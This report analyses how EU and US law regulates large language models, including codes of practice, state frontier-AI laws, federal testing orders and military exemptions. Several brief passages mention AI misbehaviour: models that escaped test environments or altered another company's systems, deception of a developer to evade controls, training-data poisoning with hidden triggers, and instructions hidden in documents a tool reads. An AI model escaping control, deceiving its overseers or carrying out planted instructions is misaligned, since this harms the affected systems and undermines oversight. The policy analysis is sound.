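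A developer that follows the safety chapter examines at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer sets the acceptable level of risk itself, but it must do so in advance and justify the level to the AI Office. It then tests the model against that level and releases it only if it passes. Outside evaluators must normally take part.

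This code resembles the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023, except that theirs would have replaced legal duties, while this one gives companies a way to meet them. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

Kroet (2025) reported that the Commission announced 26 early signatories of the Code on 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, although their governments had objected on behalf of European developers less than two years before. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

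According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* about signing, the Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the Code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the duties in that chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

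### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish violations of the model rules in the first year after they took effect. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to fix problems and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have independent experts evaluate a model, with access to its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

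The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Soares reports that it had 145 employees in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and to act early, because the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". Political pressure may discourage the Office from doing so. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

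The Digital Omnibus of July 2026, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended only one paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models, removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. According to the preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. Signing a code therefore makes it easier for a company to show that it complies, but does not prove it.

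The Omnibus made larger changes to the rules for products built on these models. The AI Office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. It supervises ChatGPT, for instance, while national authorities supervise a recruitment assistant that another company builds on an OpenAI model. National authorities also remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the justice system. For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

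A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information and technical access it will give. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine, which helps the small companies that complained in 2023. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the duty, except for developers of general-purpose models.

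The Omnibus also moved further away from regulating systems by their intended purpose. It added a ban, applicable from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made to generate such images, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The provider of a general image generator cannot avoid the ban by declaring a different purpose.

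France, Germany and Italy wanted rules on the uses of LLMs to come before rules on the models themselves, but the postponement of the high-risk rules has reversed that order. The Commission can already fine the developer of a new LLM for inadequate documentation. A company that uses the same LLM to rank job applicants will have no high-risk duties until December 2027, and the developer's duty to help that company will not apply until then either.

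## Which language models escape binding rules in the United States

Congress has not passed an AI law that covers LLMs, so the United States has never needed to exempt them from one. LLM developers are still subject to consumer protection law, criminal law and other general rules. But most American models are not subject to binding AI-specific rules, either because they took too little computation to train or because the only federal programme for them is voluntary.

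One federal duty applied for about a year. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, explain how they protected its parameters, and share the results of red-team tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplies for national defence, so a later president could cancel it without Congress. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). California and New York have since put the same threshold into state law.

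### Who the California and New York laws bind

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems. The law covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses nearly the same definitions.

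The table compares the text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), with the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Large frontier developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
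| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Named exemptions | None | University research and a state-backed research consortium |
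| Conflict with a federal contract | The state law gives way | No provision |

Large developers have the most duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify models capable of causing a catastrophe, reduce the danger and secure unreleased parameters. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. A frontier developer of any size must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions.

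Neither law sets a minimum level of safety for models. A company writes its own framework and can be fined for breaking it, so it has a reason to promise little. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version of New York's law in December 2025. It required a yearly independent audit and prohibited the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley. The amended version of March 2026 dropped both provisions and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

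Many models and companies fall outside these laws or face only part of them:

- Most models are below the threshold. Even a model with 405 billion parameters, which passes the EU's threshold with 15 trillion training tokens, would need about 41 trillion to reach the states' threshold.
- A start-up can train a frontier model and still earn less than $500 million a year. It has the basic duties, but the fines in the table apply only to large developers.
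- Companies that adapt another developer's model will rarely qualify. Fine-tuning counts towards the threshold, but both laws define a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. A defence contractor that fine-tunes an existing model would use a tiny fraction of it. Cooley still advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check.
- A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended law does not.

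California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. From 2027, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

Both laws mainly address catastrophic risks, even for the largest models. Such a risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A recruitment assistant that ranks women below equally qualified men falls well outside this definition.

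The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, generally requiring death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no known injuries, so SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report it only if the models had deceived the company in this way.

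### When a federal contract overrides California's law

California's SB 53 regulates models by size, whatever their use, but it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. The clause doesn't mention defence, and a contract with a health agency could trigger it too. But defence and intelligence agencies are the most likely to demand secrecy, which links this gap in the rules for LLMs to the military exemption.

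The word "strictly" should keep the clause narrow. Suppose the Pentagon buys a frontier model under a contract that forbids the developer to tell anyone outside the federal government about failures. If the developer then loses control of the model and someone is injured, it cannot both obey the contract and report to California within 15 days, so the duty to report no longer applies. The developer's other duties remain, including those for the version it sells to civilians. A contract that only made reporting inconvenient would not remove the duty to report.

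In California, an agency and its supplier decide how much of the law to displace, because they can create a conflict with it by adding a sentence to their contract. If the contract is classified, the state's attorney general may be unable to check whether a conflict exists. Under the EU's military exemption, by contrast, a court can ask whether a system really serves an exclusively military purpose.

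SB 53 already lets developers remove information from published documents to protect national security, and it exempts incident reports from California's public records law. These provisions would cover many legitimate concerns about secrecy in military contracts. The contract clause goes further by letting an agency keep an incident from the state regulator as well as the public.

Both states also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer's framework doesn't have to consider the possibility that lawful military use of its model will kill more than 50 people. The exclusion doesn't cover unlawful use. Loss of control that causes death or injury is also a separate ground for reporting an incident, so it can be reportable even when the military is using the model.

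New York's RAISE Act has no clause on federal contracts, so a developer whose federal contract forbade a report would have to argue that federal law overrides the act, and a court could examine that argument. But the act defines a "person" who can be a developer as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so it would not cover a government agency that trained its own frontier model.

### Federal attempts to override the states

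President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises its two main methods. A new AI Litigation Task Force would challenge state laws in court, and the government would restrict some federal funding, including broadband money, for states that did not comply with a proposed national framework. The order could not itself repeal any state law. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to do so, but Cooley advised developers that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would stand until Congress or the courts acted.

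Members of Congress then disagreed about how much state law to displace. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft's main concession to industry is a three-year block on state rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

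Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but considered it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. This objection is reasonable because the draft would have removed state laws on other subjects without necessarily replacing them, even though the duties that replaced SB 53 could protect the public better from catastrophes.

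The sponsors soon narrowed the plan, introducing its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, that version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and also override state laws.

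### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order

The federal government's main response to advanced models is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text, which sets out this procedure:

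1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together.

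Under the order, models qualify based only on their cyber abilities, with no compute threshold. This can include a small but dangerous model that SB 53 would miss, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground alone. Developers cannot check the result themselves because the test is classified.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order provides the basis for a workable system but should have made it compulsory. The Congressional Research Service says the system could miss dangerous models if developers refuse to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

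The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also written by Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. It bases this on two events in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a general release in July.

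These events show that the government can delay or withdraw a model without a licensing law. OpenAI may plausibly have complied because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic, but the events don't prove this. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects to how the government acted, with no published standard and no clear role for the courts.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* shares this complaint, calling the result "the worst version" of licensing because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Under a normal licensing law, a company could read the standard in advance and appeal a refusal. Closed frontier models, which users can reach only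 through their developers, therefore escape binding federal safety rules, but the government can still stop their release.

### The exemption for open-weight models

The June order does not distinguish between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. But the unpublished framework apparently covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The White House has not explained this choice, so the available explanations come from outside observers.

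Competition with China is probably the main reason. Chinese companies release capable open models that many American firms use, and the administration wants American alternatives. Tech Brew quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source". The chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade group had also campaigned for open models after officials suggested restricting Chinese ones.

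The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion article by the researcher Burak Oktenli, gives the fullest case for the exemption. Oktenli argues that the developer of a closed model controls its safeguards, the computers it runs on and customers' access, so the developer can keep what a review examines stable. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, thousands of others can produce their own versions, so a test of the original could be obsolete within days and still give users false confidence. Oktenli would instead test high-risk products as people use them, including their tools and network access.

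Oktenli also mentions an advantage for the armed forces, which can adapt an open model and run it themselves without depending on one company's policies or continued cooperation. This helps an army that might lose access to a supplier during a war, but it also makes the company's usage policy, which can limit what military customers do with a closed model, much harder to enforce.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) replies that publishing a model does not make it less dangerous. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the parameters of version 1.2. Under the reported rule, the government could review the closed version but not its open successor. MacCarthy adds that Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, also escaped its test environment, though it did not break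 into anyone else's systems.

Both sides accept that users can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. A supporter of the exemption can argue that this makes testing the safeguards pointless. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove closed models' safeguards, by fine-tuning or distillation. The comparison is weak, because a closed model's developer can monitor fine-tuning on its own servers and cut off a customer. That safeguards can be removed is a better argument for changing the test than for abandoning it. Reviewers could measure what the model can do with its safeguards switched off. The result would be a minimum estimate, because fine-tuning might add abilities later, but it would still have some value after someone modified the model.

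Nobody can recall a model's parameters once people have downloaded them, so a review can prevent a dangerous model from spreading only if it happens before publication. MacCarthy argues that a ban could still work afterwards, because most users get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which US law can reach. Such a ban would stop most ordinary companies, but not someone who already had a copy and enough computers to run it, and that group may include the people it is most meant to stop. This is a strong reason to test the most capable open models before they are published, even if a later ban would partly work.

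The cost of a review would burden small developers most, as Oktenli warns. A high capability threshold would reduce this problem, since few small developers can build frontier models. The competition argument is harder to answer. A mandatory American review would delay American models but not Chinese ones, unless foreign models also had to pass before companies could offer them in the United States, as MacCarthy proposes.

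For now, the exemption removes no legal duty because the programme is voluntary, but it does spare open-weight developers the informal pressure that closed developers face. It has no effect on state law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both treat making a model available for "use, modification, copying" as deployment, so an American company that publishes a frontier model has the same duties as one that sells access. These laws are harder to apply to Chinese developers. Cooley notes that California's courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state. New York's law covers models that operate even partly in the state, but New York could struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

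### Whether the bills in Congress cover government models

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three major proposals before Congress early that month, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The proposed bills differ in when the government would intervene. Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act would create evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

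All three bills place their main duties on developers, so they should cover a model that a company sells to both civilians and the Pentagon, unless their final wording excludes it. Coverage is less certain for a model built only for the government. Under the MONITOR Act, it would depend on whether private delivery to an agency counts as a release. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could examine such a model during development, before it had any customer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act could also apply during development, because it would have let the government suspend development as well as deployment.

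The bills are less likely to restrict what an agency does with a model after buying it. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act largely followed the state laws' definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the notable differences, and none of them removes the exclusion for lawful federal activity. If the final bill contains the same exclusion, developers will not have to assess the risks of lawful military use. Congress usually sets rules for the Pentagon itself in the annual defence authorization bill.

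## When the same model serves civilians and armed forces

Suppose a European company trains an LLM with 405 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It sells the model to the public. A contractor fine-tunes a copy for a defence ministry and builds a planning tool around it, and a police force later wants the same tool. The duties under the AI Act change at almost every step, even though the model itself barely changes.

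### From training to police work

Most of the Act does not yet apply during training, but the developer must notify the European Commission that the model will pass the systemic-risk threshold. Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also covers development before release.

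When the model goes on sale in the EU, the developer has all the duties for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission explains that the rules on models bind only the provider, so an employer that buys licences for its staff doesn't have to check that the model complies. An army that buys the same licences is in the same position, with or without a military exemption.

The duties that follow from fine-tuning depend on who does it. If the ministry hires a contractor to train the model further on a billion tokens of doctrine and old field reports, the work takes far less than a third of the original compute, so the contractor does not become the provider of a new model. The same would be true if the customer were civilian. Nobody has a duty under the model rules to document the new data or test whether the extra training weakened the model's safeguards.

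The result changes if the developer does the same work itself or hires a contractor to do it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the military version then counts as part of a model already on the civilian market, and the developer's duties arguably cover it too. Whether the rules apply to the same fine-tuning can therefore depend on who hired the contractor.

Next, the contractor adds maps, a database of vehicles and fuel, and a chat window, so that officers can ask for a draft plan to move a brigade. This is an AI system for exclusively military use, so the contractor and the ministry are both exempt. The exemption may make little difference, because a haulage firm's route planner would have hardly any duties under the Act either, beyond telling users that they are dealing with AI. But if the tool also recommended soldiers for promotion, its civilian equivalent would be high-risk, and the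 exemption would spare the contractor and the ministry the high-risk duties once those take effect in December 2027.

The model's developer still has to prepare documentation for civilian customers that build on the model, but it is unclear whether an exempt contractor has a right to receive it.

The exemption ends when the police start using the tool. If the contractor sells it to them, the contractor must make it comply with the Act, but if the police borrow the ministry's copy, they must do so themselves. The requirements depend largely on the task, because the Act lists only five high-risk uses in law enforcement. Assessing whether a particular suspect will reoffend can be one of them, but planning a convoy's route for a state visit probably isn't. It is already illegal to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them.

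Constantino and van der Linden think a military system that the police take over would probably be high-risk and need a CE mark, and they doubt that anyone can guarantee compliance. The fine-tuning would be a particular obstacle because the provider of a high-risk system must examine its training data for bias, and in this case some of the data are classified field reports that only ministry officials can read.

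### The exemption covers systems, but the duties attach to models

The military exemption in Article 2(3) applies to "AI systems", while the same article's exemptions for scientific research and for testing before release apply to "AI systems or AI models" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). LLM developers' duties apply to models, which, according to the Act's preamble, "do not constitute AI systems on their own" (quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026). Read literally, the military exemption therefore does not remove any of a model developer's duties.

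The contrast within Article 2 is good evidence for the literal reading, since the legislators evidently knew how to exempt models when they wanted to. The Commission also wants the exclusions interpreted narrowly, which supports the same reading. But the omission of models could be an oversight. The exemption dates from the 2021 proposal, which regulated only systems, so the word "systems" then covered everything in its scope. The legislators may have updated the other two exemptions when they added the chapter on models and forgotten this one.

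A broader reading can rely on the opening sentence of Article 2(3), which protects member states' powers over national security from the whole Act, not just from its rules on systems. If the AI Office demanded access to a model a company had trained for one country's intelligence service, the government could argue that the demand interfered with those powers, even if the law classed the software as a model rather than a system.

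For a model also sold to civilians, this disagreement hardly matters. The civilian sale triggers the developer's duties, and nothing in Article 2(3) suggests that a later sale to an army cancels them. It is less certain how far those duties extend to military use. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, including malfunctions that lead, even indirectly, to a death. The definition seems to apply if the model misreads a map and the planning tool sends a convoy into a minefield. But the developer may never find out, because the tool runs on the ministry's own network. If the developer does find out, the ministry may order it to keep the incident secret, and the Act has no rule like California's for which obligation prevails.

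For a version that only armed forces receive, the answer depends on where the version came from:

| Origin of the military version | Duties under the model rules | How certain this is |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer fine-tunes its civilian model | The developer's existing duties probably cover the new version | The Commission's guidelines support it, but they are not binding |
| A contractor fine-tunes the model for the ministry, using less than a third of the original compute | None for the contractor | Fairly certain under the same guidelines |
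| A company trains a new model for an EU army alone | All of them on the literal reading, none on the broader one | Unsettled |
| A ministry trains a model for its own forces | Probably none, because the ministry does not supply it commercially | Fairly certain |

The third case is the hardest. A sale to a ministry is still a commercial supply, so the company seems to place the model on the market even with only one customer. It might try to avoid this by delivering a finished tool without handing over the model. But under the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and supplies that system or puts it into service. Pistillo uses this passage to argue that the Act covers models that AI companies use internally. The same reasoning could apply to a military tool, but it is weaker there because the model duties apply "in addition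 to those for AI systems", and an exempt tool has no system duties.

A court would probably prefer the broader reading for a model that a company trains only for one country's forces. Otherwise, the AI Office could demand technical files and test access for the model inside a weapon while the weapon stayed exempt. Once the model also has a civilian customer, the literal reading is better.

### Four military products

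Armed forces have so far obtained LLMs mainly by adapting civilian ones. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei et al., 2025) surveys national LLM programmes and finds that countries either train models from scratch or fine-tune existing ones such as Meta's Llama. The military uses it mentions, in the United States and China, are analysing publicly available intelligence and drafting replies that follow military communication protocols.

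In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that handle classified material. The company said they refuse less often when given classified information and understand intelligence documents better. Anthropic supplies them to American agencies, so they are not on the EU market. If a European developer derived a similar version from its civilian model, that version would count as part of the same model under the Commission's approach, and the developer would have to consider it when assessing risks.

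The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which opened in December 2025, is closer to a purchase of licences for office staff. It gives military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chatbots for unclassified work, starting with a government edition of Google's Gemini. If a European ministry set up such a platform, the companies behind the chatbots would still have all their duties under the rules for AI models, and the ministry would have none.

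Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data and sells software to the Pentagon, released Defense Llama in November 2024 after fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 on material that included military doctrine and international humanitarian law. Meta had prohibited military uses of Llama until that month, when it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. In Europe, a contractor in Scale AI's position would probably have no duties under the Act, because its fine-tuning would be below the limit and its product would be an exempt system.

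In a June 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, including members of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese armed forces' main research institute, described a model called ChatBIT. Without asking Meta, they had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer questions on military matters. Meta said that this use was unauthorised, but it had no means of taking the parameters back. It is not known whether Chinese forces ever used ChatBIT in operations.

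ChatBIT also shows how little computation a military adaptation needs. Even if Meta trained the original model on two trillion tokens, the training would have taken about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly one sixtieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A law that relies on such a threshold would not have required anyone to test that model for dangerous abilities before its release.

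### Personal data and security weaknesses in commercial models

Soldiers and civilians who use the same model are exposed to the same defects. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers have focused on whether LLMs could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and neglected the tasks armies already want LLMs to help with, which are intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker heads the messaging service Signal.

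They argue that personal data in commercial models could help an enemy army watch or target the people it describes, and that no known method reliably prevents this. Developers train these models on text from the web and from data brokers, which includes details about private individuals. Attackers can recover some of that text by sending the finished model enough queries, even without seeing its parameters.

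The first two steps are well supported, but the evidence for the third is weak. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, the deadliest systems they discuss, are not foundation models. Israel used all three in Gaza. In another of their examples, someone used smart glasses to photograph strangers, a face search service to find web pages about them, and an LLM to work out their names and jobs from those pages. Removing personal data from the LLM's training data would not have prevented this, because the personal data came from the web pages.

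An army that wants to find someone also has better sources, such as phone records or a data broker's files, than the incomplete personal data a language model has memorized. The more convincing worry is that LLMs make it easy to search through personal data that someone has already collected. Limits on the sale of such data, which Khlaaf and colleagues also recommend, would address this more directly than removing personal data from training sets.

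Their argument about security is stronger. An attacker can hide a trigger that changes a model's behaviour by planting text on websites that developers later copy into their training data. The people developers pay to rate a model's answers could also distort its behaviour, deliberately or by accident. Military engineers normally demand traceability, a record of where every component came from and who worked on it, but nobody can provide this for trillions of words from the internet. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

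Running a military planning tool on a closed network stops some attacks, because enemies cannot type anything into it, but it does not remove a trigger that is already in the model. An enemy can also still hide instructions in documents that the tool will read, such as social media posts that analysts collect. Anyone can buy access to the civilian version and practise an attack on it before trying it on the military version. Open-weight models make this even easier. Defense Llama and ChatBIT both derive from Meta's published models, so each side can study the kind of model the other started from.

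Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armed forces may have to separate their models from commercial ones entirely. They concede that a purely military model would still make mistakes and leak its training data. Another drawback is that in the EU, the testing and security duties for large civilian models might not apply to a model that only an army uses, depending on how the courts read Article 2(3). A traceability requirement seems the better first step, at least for fine-tuning, where the contractor chooses the data and can keep a record of it.

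### Military systems in civilian life

AI also moves from armed forces to civilian users, without the assessment that a civilian product would have had. The developer may never have made the records needed to show whether it complies with the Act.

The two EU-funded defence projects that Besliu examined in March 2026 involve companies with both civilian and military customers. HENSOLDT, a German sensor manufacturer that takes part in FaRADAI, also makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft. Indra, the Spanish company that leads EU-GUARDIAN, sells its IndraMind product for both defence operations and civil infrastructure.

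Neither example proves that military AI has reached civilians unchecked. HENSOLDT told Besliu that nobody had deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. But neither company explained what stops data, tools and know-how from passing between the military and civilian sides of its business. HENSOLDT referred questions about FaRADAI to the project's coordinator and the EU. The Commission said the European Defence Fund only finances research and development and "does not go further than that".

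Transferring know-how is legally simpler than transferring a whole system. If Indra used lessons from a military project to write a new program for a power company, that program would be an ordinary civilian product, and Indra would have to meet any requirements from the start. A trained model is a harder case because it still reflects the military data it was trained on, even if the company rewrites the code around it.

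The experts whom Besliu interviewed disagree about how serious this is. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights network EDRi thinks checking a system when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data or what it assumed. Ajanovic adds that military systems treat people as potential threats and continue to do so in civilian use. Ajanovic also says governments have routinely used surveillance tools meant for detecting terrorists against street protesters. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify replies that procurement and certification rules already govern military AI.

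Gambula is probably right that most military systems have passed some test, but the test may not have covered what civilian users need to know. An army checks whether software recognises people near a base at night. A police force would also need to know how often it misidentifies people of different ages and skin colours in a crowded street. Frank Slijper of the peace organisation PAX uses face recognition as an example. An Israeli military intelligence unit has used software from the Israeli company Corsight to help identify potential targets. Corsight claims that its software can recognise people with less than half of the face visible. Even if an army accepts the errors that come from identifying people this way, a city police force has no comparable reason to accept them.

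They also propose different remedies. Ajanovic wants prohibitions and oversight for military AI itself, which the EU could hardly impose under its present treaties. Gambula points to existing European frameworks that national authorities can adopt voluntarily, including a reference system for defence standards and the commitments that governments make when they develop weapons jointly. These could give EU-funded projects a common baseline, although they were written to help armies cooperate, not to protect civilians. As a modest addition, the European Defence Fund could require companies to record where their training data came from and how they tested the model. The records could stay secret until someone proposed a civilian use, when an assessor could use them to evaluate the model.

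### How civil rules affect exempt armed forces

Civil rules can affect armies that are exempt from them, because the armies depend on the same companies, data and technical standards as everyone else. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) warns that the Act may still affect defence despite excluding it. Cheverton (2025) gives the most detailed account in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Cheverton worked for the British defence ministry for fifteen years. The paper's sponsor, PrimerAI, sells AI to defence customers and has an interest in how governments regulate it.

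The clearest effect is on what armed forces can buy. If a developer keeps a model out of Europe because of the rules for general-purpose models, European armies may lose access to it along with the public. Limits on police use of AI can also make surveillance software harder to obtain, because a company with fewer police customers has to recover its costs from the intelligence services that remain, or may not develop the product at all. Cheverton also mentions competition law, since a few large companies dominate the supply of the most capable models and a court could order one to break up.

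Data are a second shared resource. Privacy and copyright law can limit what text developers can use to train models, and restrictions on sending data abroad can make it harder for allies to build a system together. Cheverton thinks these limits could harm defence, whereas *Mind the Gap* treats tighter limits on personal data as good for national security. These views can both be right, because an army benefits when its own supplier has more data, but its country's citizens are more exposed when a foreign army can use the same model.

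Cheverton is much more positive about standards, and advises defence ministries to follow civilian ones as far as possible. This lowers costs and lets equipment from different countries work together. It can also be necessary for safety, for example where military and civilian drones share airspace. NATO has been developing a certification standard for responsible military AI, and its standardisation office could decide which civilian standards suit armed forces and where the forces need their own.

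Some of the other risks in the paper seem smaller. Cheverton worries that a public register of AI models could help an enemy even if it left out military versions, because it might list the commercial models they are built on. But most commercial models are already public knowledge. The sensitive information is which army uses which model, and a register would not have to include that.

*The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (2024), from CNAS, another American think tank, predicts more boldly that because AI is dual use, the Act will "undoubtedly" affect military innovation and could make companies less able to develop systems that armies need. It describes how high-risk systems must be screened before sale and evaluated again afterwards. Those requirements do not apply yet, so they can hardly have delayed many military products, although some companies may have changed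 their plans in advance. They will never apply to a company that sells only to armed forces, so the burden will fall mainly on companies with both civilian and military customers. Cheverton's paper, too, mostly describes possible effects rather than observed ones.

The rules can also help armed forces. A defence ministry in a small country has little power to make a large AI company test its model or explain its limits, but the Act requires the company to do both for its civilian market. A contractor that builds a planning tool on the model can benefit from the resulting documentation. The Act does not give a ministry that only buys licences the right to see this documentation, so the ministry would have to ask for it in the contract.

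## Limits set by contract in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

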